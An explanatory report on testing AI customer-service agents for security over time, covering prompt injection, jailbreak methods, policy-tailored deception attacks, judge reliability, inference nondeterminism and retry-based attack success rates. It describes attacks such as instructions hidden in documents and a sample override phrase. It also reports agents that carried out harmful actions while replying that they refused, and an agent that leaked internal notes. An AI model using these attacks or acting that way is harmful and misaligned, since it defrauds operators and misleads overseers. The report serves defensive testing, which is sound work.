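# Continuous security assessment of AI models that drift and are retrained

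## What a security test of an AI model covers, and how the system can change afterwards

A security assessment of an AI model is an organised attempt to find out whether someone can make the model, or the software around it, do what its owner has forbidden. The practice comes from ordinary computer security. NIST, the US standards institute, defines testing in its 2008 guide to the subject as exercising a system "under specified conditions to compare actual and expected behaviors". In a penetration test, the best-known form, assessors attack a system with the tools and techniques of real attackers and report how far they got. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *CHECK penetration testing*, compares this to a health check that finds high blood pressure before it does any harm. Three of the seven definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* glossary entry add that the assessors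 work under constraints, which limit what they can conclude. For example, two weeks of attempts by three people cannot establish that a system is secure.

For AI systems the more common term is red teaming, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines as structured testing, often with an attacker's methods, to find flaws, including unforeseen behaviour. Under either name, the result describes one version of a system at the time of the test, but the owner usually relies on that result for months.

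### A customer-service assistant and its parts

Suppose an online shop puts an assistant on its website that can answer customers' typed questions, look up orders and issue refunds. The assistant uses a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and builds a reply one token at a time, each time computing how likely every possible next token is. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training, determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, usually specialised dataset, such as the shop's old support chats. Retraining, in the broad sense, is any further or repeated training that produces new weights, from a small fine-tune to a new training run.

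The shop probably rents its model from a provider rather than training its own. It sends text to an endpoint, the network address at which the provider serves the model. The shop's software puts a system prompt before each customer's message, with standing instructions such as "refund only unopened goods returned within 30 days". The software also adds the order record and any relevant policy documents. If the model's output contains a request to use the refund tool, the software carries out the request and refunds the money. A model that works with tools in a loop like this is an agent.

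The shop controls the assistant's system prompt and tools, the provider controls the weights and the endpoint, and neither controls what customers type. Vassilev and colleagues describe this division of labour as common for generative AI.

### What the testers look for

Testers of such an assistant look mainly for forbidden answers, leaked data, obedience to instructions hidden in documents, and unauthorised actions. This list matches the industry's concerns. OWASP (2026), a community of security practitioners, ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the top three as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (an AI system with more power to act than is safe). The ranking partly reflects opinion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM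 Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners' fears about data disclosure closely match the record of real incidents, but their fears about prompt injection do not.

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer that its safety training should prevent. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* lists the usual methods: role-play, hypothetical scenarios, encoded text, and pressure that builds over several messages. In a shop, the forbidden answers are often mundane. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and the wrong replies are to promise it or to claim that the request has gone to the finance department.

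An agent can leak data even when its plan is right. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) contains a refund conversation in which the agent wrote in its planning text that it would mention only a "specialized review" and keep the internal flags private. The agent then told the customer the reasons for the review, including internally noted "concerns about past refund behavior".

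Prompt injection exploits the fact that the shop's software joins its own instructions and other people's text into a single input. A customer can do this directly, by typing something like "ignore your earlier rules". In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text somewhere the assistant will later read it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV that a model will score. This can work because the model predicts each next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process reliably separates instructions from other text. A shop faces the same problem in its support tickets. Another task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* asks for a status update on a ticket where the testers have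 planted a false lead, a customer's comment that a staff member had promised a full refund.

Unauthorised actions cost the shop money most directly. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built an automated attacker for customer-service agents. It reads the company's policy, works out which facts would get a request rejected, leaves those out and supplies false ones. For instance, a passenger whose ticket cannot be cancelled might claim to have bought insurance, hoping that the agent does not check. The researchers counted an attack as successful only when the agent performed the specific forbidden action. If the agent got confused and did nothing, they counted the attack as a failure, even though the agent had also failed at its job.

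### How testers score an attack

A test needs a judge to decide whether each attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model that reads the conversation, or a program that inspects the shop's records. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used programs that inspect records in simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal. Agents built with two common toolkits, one from OpenAI and one from Google, frequently carried out the harmful action and then replied that they refused to do it. A judge that read only the final reply would have marked those attempts as safe.

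The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a forbidden output or action, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how attempts were counted. Nakash and colleagues ran each scenario four times and also calculated the chance that at least one of several attempts would work. In their airline tests with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, that chance was 70.0% for one attempt, 79.2% for two and 83.8% for three. The last figure better reflects the risk when a customer can open a new chat after each refusal. Conversation length also matters. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, found that tests with single messages and tests with longer conversations ranked the same models in different orders.

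The choice of attacks matters at least as much. Claude Code, the most robust agent that Chen and colleagues tested, failed against about a quarter of the attacks. But the team had optimised those attacks against a stand-in agent, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary dishonest customer would succeed. Attacks also succeeded less often in payment and e-commerce settings than in email and chat.

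### Four things that people call drift

Months after the test, someone at the shop notices that the assistant "has drifted". That could mean any of four things, and how useful the old report still is depends on which one it is.

An assistant can respond differently to the same message even when the system has not changed. For example, it may refuse to make a payment the first time a tester asks and make it the second time. This output variation comes from the way the model chooses tokens and the way the provider's machines run it. An earlier test result is still as valid as it was on the day, but it is only a sample of the assistant's behaviour. A record of 97 refusals in 100 attempts is therefore still a usable estimate of how often the assistant refuses, while a single refusal was always weak evidence.

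The weights may be new because the provider has put a newer model behind the endpoint or the shop has had its model fine-tuned. The old result then describes a model that the shop no longer uses. The recorded attacks are still worth running again, and the recorded scores give a baseline for comparison. How well the old pass predicts a new one depends on how much of the earlier behaviour survived the training, which can only be determined by measurement.

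Changing the configuration or serving system does not change the model's weights. For example, an employee may shorten the system prompt, raise the refund limit or connect a folder of supplier documents, or an engineer at the provider may alter a filter. The old test result still applies to whatever the change did not affect, but that can be hard to determine. Chen and colleagues found that protective instructions in the prompt lowered the success rate of attacks on some agents, so an employee who shortens a long system prompt may delete a defence. The supplier documents give attackers a new place to hide instructions, which the earlier testers could not have tested. Repairs are changes too, so once the shop has fixed what the testers found, their report no longer describes the current system. OWASP's *AI security testing* includes a retest after fixes among its steps.

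The last possibility is that the assistant stays the same while its surroundings change. Customers start writing in a language that the testers never used, or a new trick for getting refunds spreads on a forum. The test results still hold for the old attacks, but those make up a shrinking share of what people now try. In airline tests by Nakash and colleagues, a well-known generic jailbreak succeeded in 35% of attempts, emotional pressure in 50%, and an attack tailored to the company's policy in 70%. The tests covered only 20 scenarios and used models from 2024, so the rates are not a guide to current systems, but the gap between them came from the attacker's method. A shop that tested against the generic jailbreak in January and faced the tailored attack in June could see its failure rate double without having changed anything itself.

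The term "drift" is most useful for a gradual or unannounced change, after the assessment, in a system's behaviour or in the inputs and attacks it receives. This definition excludes output variation and new models that the provider announces. If the provider replaces the model without notice, the shop experiences drift, because it can observe only that the assistant behaves differently.

### The argument for renewing a result

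The case for repeated assessment has a simple form:

1. A security result holds for the system that the testers examined, in the configuration they used and against the attacks they tried.
2. After the test, the system or its surroundings change.
3. Some of these changes affect security.
4. So the result needs renewing.

Practitioners often treat all of this as obvious. NHIMG, which sells security training, asserts that one-time red-team reports "age quickly" because prompts, documents, tools and models keep changing. That may well be right, but some of the premises need much more support than others.

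A security test takes place under specified conditions, so almost by definition its result describes the system under those conditions. People can still disagree about how far the result extends beyond them, and most owners assume, without saying so, that it extends quite far. Whether the system has changed since the test is partly a matter of record. A shop that uses a provider's model knows when it edited its own system prompt, but it doesn't know what the provider changed behind the endpoint. Finding that out requires someone to watch live services over time.

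Most of the empirical burden falls on the third premise. As worded, a single example would make it true, and that is too little to base a schedule on. The shop needs to know how often a change affects security and by how much. If a typical model update moved the attack success rate from 4% to 4.1%, a yearly test would do. If one update in ten doubled it, a yearly test could leave the shop exposed for most of a year. (These figures are invented, to show what is at stake.)

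There is also an unstated premise that nobody can tell harmful changes from harmless ones without testing. If the shop could sort them by reading the provider's release notes, it would only need to retest after the worrying ones.

### What is different from ordinary software

Ordinary software also changes all the time, and good practice already goes further than an annual test, which is the minimum for US federal agencies. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the UK government's guidance for teams that build public services, says teams should test frequently as they build, especially around major changes to the code. The UK Health Security Agency's *Penetration testing* tells its teams to revise the scope of their tests as the architecture, the threats or the sensitivity of the data change. The argument above applies to any software, and AI models only make some of its premises harder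 to avoid.

One reason is that people can read a change in code. An engineer can compare two versions line by line, see that only the delivery page is different, and limit the retest to that page. The comparison is imperfect, and updates to outside components regularly surprise software teams, but it narrows the search. Fine-tuning can change a huge number of weights at once, and no one can tell from reading them how the model's handling of refunds has changed. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to check a model's weights for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source code.

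Repairs to AI models also give weaker guarantees than repairs to ordinary software. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, the attacker types a database command into a form field. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the field as data whatever it contains. The repair covers every possible input, including those the testers didn't try. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, and that filters for known attack phrases fail because there are endless ways to reword an attack. A passed test for prompt injection is therefore evidence only about the wordings the testers tried and perhaps similar ones. Even that evidence is limited because the model's output varies, so a wording that failed in the test may succeed on another attempt.

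A third difference, dependence on an outside provider, is mostly one of degree, since companies have long rented software that changes without notice.

Much of the assistant is still ordinary software, and David C advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. If the shop's payment service itself checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the refund does not exceed the price paid, a test of that check stays valid however often the model is retrained, until somebody changes the payment code or the systems it depends on. If the assessors record which protections are in code and which depend on the model's replies, the shop can see which findings may no longer hold for a new model.

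## Why the same input produces different outputs

The shop's assistant might refuse a dishonest refund request in 97 of 100 attempts but not in the other three, even though the tester typed the same words each time and nobody changed the weights or the system prompt. The outputs differ partly because the model's software deliberately introduces randomness. Rounding errors in the provider's machines also contribute, and the shop's own software may send the model different text even when the customer types the same message.

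### From scores to a token

At each step a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice. Lowering T widens the gaps between the scores, which gives the highest-scoring token a larger probability. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

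Suppose the assistant has begun its reply to a refund request with "I", and only two continuations matter: "cannot", with a score of 2.00, and "can", with a score of 1.98. At a temperature of T = 1, "cannot" has a probability of exp(2.00)/(exp(2.00) + exp(1.98)) = 7.389/14.632, or 50.5%. The table shows this probability at lower temperatures, and its last column shows it for a second run in which rounding errors have moved each score by less than 0.02.

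| Temperature | Chance of "cannot" with scores 2.00 and 1.98 | Chance of "cannot" with scores 1.984 and 1.992 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.01 | 88.1% | 31.0% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At T = 1, the rounding errors lower the probability of "cannot" by less than one percentage point, but at T = 0 they change which token is chosen. Setting T to 0 removes random sampling, but it also makes the choice between two nearly tied tokens as sensitive as possible to rounding. It still reduces variation overall, because most choices are not that close.

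A single token can change the rest of a reply, because the model computes every later token from text that includes it. A reply that starts "I can" will probably go on to offer the refund. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace this process through a customer-support agent in *The Token Not Taken*. Given the same customer message, the agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. The result of each action goes into the model's next input, so two runs that differed by a word can soon be handling different situations.

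### Why temperature zero is not repeatable

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they have to round. Model services commonly use a 16-bit format called BF16, in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart. The scores 2.00 and 1.98 are only three steps apart in this format.

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1.0 and the next BF16 number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1.0 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each result rounds back down to 1.0. A language model computes its scores through an enormous number of such sums.

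*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that unpredictable timing in the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the model is mostly not why the order of addition differs between two identical requests. A GPU has many cores working at once, and the unpredictable order in which they finish is a common explanation for the difference. But the operations that generate text almost never let the finishing order decide how a sum adds up. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on one GPU gave a result identical to the last bit every time.

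The size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together, changes with how busy the server is. In a large batch, each core can work through whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order in which the numbers are added, and therefore the rounding. The server would return exactly the same answers if it were given exactly the same set of requests, but no single customer controls what the others send. Other customers' requests can affect the rounding through the batch size, although their text does not leak into the reply. An attack that fails at a quiet time could therefore succeed at a busy one, even with the temperature at zero both times.

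As a remedy, Thinking Machines Lab proposes batch-invariant kernels, which are small GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

### How far the answers move apart

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights, at temperature 0. The 1,000-token replies came in 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

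The figure of eighty versions sounds worse than it is because it counts any difference in wording as a new answer. A reply of 1,000 tokens also has 1,000 opportunities for a near-tie between candidate tokens, far more than a two-line refusal. The test used one prompt and one model, so it shows that the effect exists and that the remedy works, but not how often a decision would change.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how quickly replies diverge in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using several thousand short texts. At temperature 0 in BF16, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs. At the twentieth token, a quarter of the pairs of runs differed. In FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. In the 32-bit format FP32, no pair differed at any position checked. The inputs were film reviews,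 text messages and quiz questions, given to the models as raw text without instructions. That probably makes near-ties between tokens more common than they would be for an assistant with a clear task, so the percentages may not apply to refusals.

Khatri was studying probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. Some companies use them to watch for misuse. The probe's verdict changed in about 0.1% of cases when two runs had produced the same tokens, and in 12.9% when the tokens had diverged. So rounding has little direct effect on this kind of monitor, but its verdicts can't be more consistent than the text it monitors.

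Yuan and colleagues tested whether different text also means a different result. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems with greedy decoding, in twelve hardware settings: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation across the twelve settings of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of that model's responses also varied by about 9,000 tokens.

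The 9-point spread amounts to about three problems, because the competition set has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by 1.04 points. The two models that do not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on both sets. Long answers and small test sets both seem to increase the variation, and a security test of an agent may well have both.

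The researchers also looked at what happens where two runs part. In one of their examples, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A gap of nearly six points is not what most people would call a tie, so the errors that build up inside a model can be larger than the single rounding step in the addition example. (Near-tied tokens have a use as well, since they are sensitive detectors of changes in a service.)

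Even in FP32, some answers to the 500 problems were not identical across settings (2.2% according to the paper's text, 5.8% according to an appendix), compared with nearly all of them in BF16. FP32 also needs twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits but computing in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

Their more useful finding for a tester is that averaging over many runs made the results more reproducible. When they set the temperature to 0.7 and averaged over 64 runs, the accuracy of the same reasoning model on the same 30 problems varied by only 0.37 points between hardware settings. (They used six settings for this, not twelve.) With 16 runs, it varied by 1.7 points. A single pass at temperature 0 was by far the less reproducible method here, although it looks more controlled.

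### Variation that enters outside the model

In a working assistant, the text the model receives often changes even when the user's message stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal list the sources of this change: the documents that a search returns, the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, the list of available tools, live databases and the clock. The software around the model adds more variation through timeouts, retries and the rules for reading the model's output.

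In the shop, a customer might send "Where is my refund?" on Monday and again on Thursday. By Thursday, the order record shows a returned parcel, the document search ranks a different paragraph of the returns policy first, and the payment service takes too long to respond, so the software tries again. A different reply on Thursday may be correct. Fixing the temperature and the random numbers would not have prevented the difference, because no model setting can stop the order record from changing.

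To narrow down the cause, the shop should record the complete text the model received and everything the tools returned. If the recorded inputs of two runs differ, the shop should check its own systems first. If they are identical and the replies still differ, the cause is either random sampling or something on the provider's side.

The shop can see very little of what happens on the provider's side. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) lists sources of variation that may operate behind a rented endpoint, including changing batches, mixed hardware, caches and traffic management, and notes that they vary between providers and over time. Mixed hardware alone could change the output, given what Yuan and colleagues found with two types of GPU.

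Outputs can also vary because of routing. Several companies may serve the same publicly available model, and an intermediary may send each request to whichever is cheapest or fastest at that moment. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured such services and found that those listed under one model name differed widely in speed and in how reliably they handled requests. Unofficial resellers are worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited their endpoints and found that 45.83% failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's outputs with those of the model it is supposed to be. A failed check does not identify the model actually running, though some endpoints' fingerprints matched a different model. If a router alternates between two models, a tester who sees 97 refusals and 3 failures may be seeing the combined results of a safe model and an unsafe one, in which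 case the 3% failure rate describes neither model.

### Making inference deterministic

Thinking Machines Lab regards the variation as a fault that engineers can and should remove, and for testing there is a good deal to be said for that. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts on an ordinary service, an engineer who tries to repair it can't easily tell a successful repair from ninety-nine lucky runs. On a deterministic system the engineer can replay the failure, change one thing and see whether it goes away. Comparing versions becomes easier too. If a fixed set of inputs always produced the same outputs before an update and one of them is different afterwards, something has changed. (Whether the change matters is a separate question.)

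Deterministic inference is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's own trial, 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement. Later work has reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary fast kernels and controls batch shape instead, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

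On a shared service, one request that needs determinism can slow down the others. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single such request forced its whole batch through slower kernels, reducing throughput by 56% for everyone in the batch. The paper suggests that slowdowns like this may be why providers have largely limited deterministic inference to debugging and verification.

Even with batch-invariant kernels, answers can change when the provider splits the model over a different number of GPUs, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) points out. According to *Vosti* (2026), even perfect kernels can give different answers if the serving software splits a long prompt differently or takes part of a calculation from a cache, so the guarantee of identical outputs has to cover the whole system.

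Even a complete guarantee of determinism would apply only to repeats of exactly the same input. If a customer adds "please", every score shifts a little, and the shift could easily be larger than a rounding error, so a near-tie between scores may fall the other way. Each rewording therefore gives an attacker something somewhat like a new random draw, and one refusal from a deterministic system is only one sample of how it responds to similar inputs.

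### Whether determinism hides risk

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic inference makes models look safer than they are. If a prompt has probability q of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 0.01 and k = 16, that is about 15%. A test that checks only the greedy reply will record zero risk if that reply is harmless, even though a real attacker may get many attempts.

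Researchers tested seven models against a collection of jailbreaks. For a small reasoning model from the DeepSeek family, the attack success rate was 3% when they counted only the greedy reply and 28% when they counted a prompt as broken if any of eight sampled replies was harmful. For Phi-2, an older and weaker model, the rates were 60% and 75%. They concluded that the better a model looks under greedy decoding, the larger the share of its risk that stays hidden.

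The formula is right, but the rest of the argument wrongly treats determinism and greedy decoding as the same thing. A computer's random draws are calculated from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. *Batch Invariance*, from the documentation of vLLM, another common serving program, shows a request at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed whose output is repeatable. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* recommends using seeds to get several replies that are both diverse and reproducible. Such a system doesn't hide the model's range of behaviour, because a tester can draw 1,000 different replies, find the ten harmful ones and replay each of them exactly.

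The comparison is also uneven because it sets one greedy reply against the worst of eight sampled ones. More attempts will find more failures under any method that varies its replies. The paper reports that the success rate with a single sampled reply was close to zero for many models and rose sharply only as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that the gap comes mainly from the number of attempts and much less from the decoding method.

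The attack success rates may be simulated. The caption of the table that reports them refers to "our simulations", and another caption in the paper mentions "simulated values", although the text describes an experiment on real models. Until this is cleared up, the 3% and 28% are best read as an illustration. Even if the rates were measured, the supposed trend among more capable models would need better evidence, because it rests on seven mostly small models, several of them old.

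The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is essential for reconstructing an incident and for regression tests, which rerun a fixed set of inputs after a change. Thinking Machines Lab does not claim that one greedy reply is an adequate safety test. The objection still applies to the common shortcut of testing only at temperature 0. If the shop's assistant runs at temperature 0.7, such a test examines a system that no customer will use. The test should run at the live service's temperature, with many draws per attack, and with seeds recorded wherever the serving software supports them.

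A shop that rents its model usually can't choose the kernels, the hardware or the batch. OpenAI lets customers set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" outputs, according to its documentation as reported by Joshi and colleagues. For most of its tests, the shop will therefore have to treat each reply as one sample among many and count how often the assistant fails.

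## What happens when the same security test is run many times

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, and recorded how often the verdict changed. The requests came from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, in plain wording with no jailbreak added. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters and publicly available weights. Each answered every request at four temperatures, with five seeds at each, which gave 70,080 answers. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each answer was a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

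### How often the verdict changes

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. The table shows how many did when the temperature was fixed and only the seed changed.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
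| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of these changes are milder than a switch from refusal to full help. Across all 20 runs, an average of 24.9% of requests changed labels. That share fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a single run matches the majority verdict of the five runs at the same temperature. The rate was 98.7% at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These rates are slightly inflated because the single run is one of the five that decide the majority. A majority is also an odd standard for a security test. If the model refuses a request four times and answers it fully once, the majority verdict is "refusal", and the run that exposed the problem counts as wrong.

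Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied most. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By this measure, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking, 20% of those about misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen attributes this to safety training, which gives clear guidance on self-harm but much less on whether reproducing a text is harmful. Copyright requests made up about an eighth of the set, so the overall figures would probably have been lower without them. By analogy, the shop's assistant is likely to be less consistent about returns at the edge of the policy, such as an opened box sent back on the last permitted day, than about a demand for another customer's card details.

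Scores can vary widely between runs when the prompts contain jailbreaks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They drew ten answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6, and a judge scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful to the attacker). Most prompts received the same score all ten times, but the scores for nearly one in five ranged from 0 to 1, and those for about a quarter differed by at least 0.75. A tester who tried one of these varying prompts only once could have recorded either a refusal or a complete failure.

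### How much of the change comes from the judge

When a model gives exactly the same text five times and the labels differ, the difference must come from the judge. Larsen used this to measure judge noise at temperature 0. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 requests, and the judge labelled nine of those sets (5.8%) inconsistently. Llama produced 643 such sets, and the judge labelled only one inconsistently.

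At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0 therefore came from inconsistent judging. The real number is probably higher, because the check covers only identical answers. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other 722 requests, it would account for about 50 of the 81 changes, though nine cases are too few to make that estimate very reliable. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, so its labels varied for the same reason the models' answers did.

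Two judges may also apply different standards. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same label to 89.1% of about 35,000 answers. When Larsen kept only the answers on which they agreed, the share of requests whose labels changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error does not explain the whole drop, because judges disagree most about borderline answers, and a model that really is inconsistent will produce many of them.

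### Why averages mislead when an attacker can retry

Joshi and colleagues use the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It assumes that each attempt succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1% and k = 100, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366, which gives the attacker about a 63% chance of success. The probability passes one half at the 69th attempt. If an assistant refuses a dishonest refund 99% of the time, someone with a script that opens 100 chats will probably still get the money.

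In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. With one answer per request, none of three judging methods recorded a success. The researchers then drew 100 answers per request at temperature 0.8 and counted the requests with at least one success. The share of such requests was 100% according to a search for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model with a detailed scoring guide. One researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%.

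Part of that disagreement arises because the retry formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. The tester then records a successful attack that never happened. In this experiment, some answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five models the same 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each, again without jailbreaks. With one greedily decoded answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B.

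With so many answers, even a judge that errs once in 10,000 would flag 63% of perfectly safe requests. But such errors seem unlikely to explain most of the 74%. The same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so its average error rate on Olmo's answers would be at most about 1 in 50,000. Unless the judge is far less accurate on Llama's answers, most of the difference between the two models is real.

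### When attempts are not independent or not equally likely to succeed

The formula assumes that p is fixed and the attempts are independent, but ordinary use often breaks both conditions. A fully deterministic service gives the same reply to the same message every time, so resending a message achieves nothing. Within one conversation, the model's next reply depends partly on its earlier refusal, so a second attempt is not independent of the first. An attacker who learns from each refusal can raise p. A shop that blocks an account after five refused requests limits k.

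Success rates also vary between attacks, which an average doesn't show. Two assistants could each fail on 1% of attempts in a test with 100 attack wordings. Against the first, every wording works 1% of the time, so if each were tried 100 times, about 63 would work at least once. Against the second, one wording always works and the other 99 never do, so repeating them adds nothing, but an attacker who tries every wording once is certain to succeed.

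In published tests of prompt injection, success rates grow more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that Anthropic model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives results for the model's successor, Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The table compares the measured rates with the formula's predictions if every attempt had the average chance of success.

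| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

One would expect this shortfall if some attacks had almost no chance of success, however often the attacker repeated them. Even so, repetition at least quadrupled the success rate in every row, and these models are much more capable than the small ones in Larsen's experiment. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted the attack in all 200 attempts. Retrying helps an attacker only where p is above zero, although 200 failures cannot prove that p is exactly zero.

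### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Few testers can collect 10,000 answers to every prompt, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from smaller samples. The obvious method is to measure each request's success rate in, say, 100 attempts and put that rate into the retry formula. This fails for requests that never succeed in those 100 attempts, because it assigns them a rate of zero and predicts that they never will. A request with a true success rate of 0.3% has a 74% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but only a 5% chance of none in 1,000.

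Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how the rates are spread across all the requests. They assume that the spread follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that remain unbroken then shrinks roughly as a power of the number of attempts, which gives

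share broken after N attempts = 1 − (1 − share broken after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

where the researchers estimate α from the small test. For example, if 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%.

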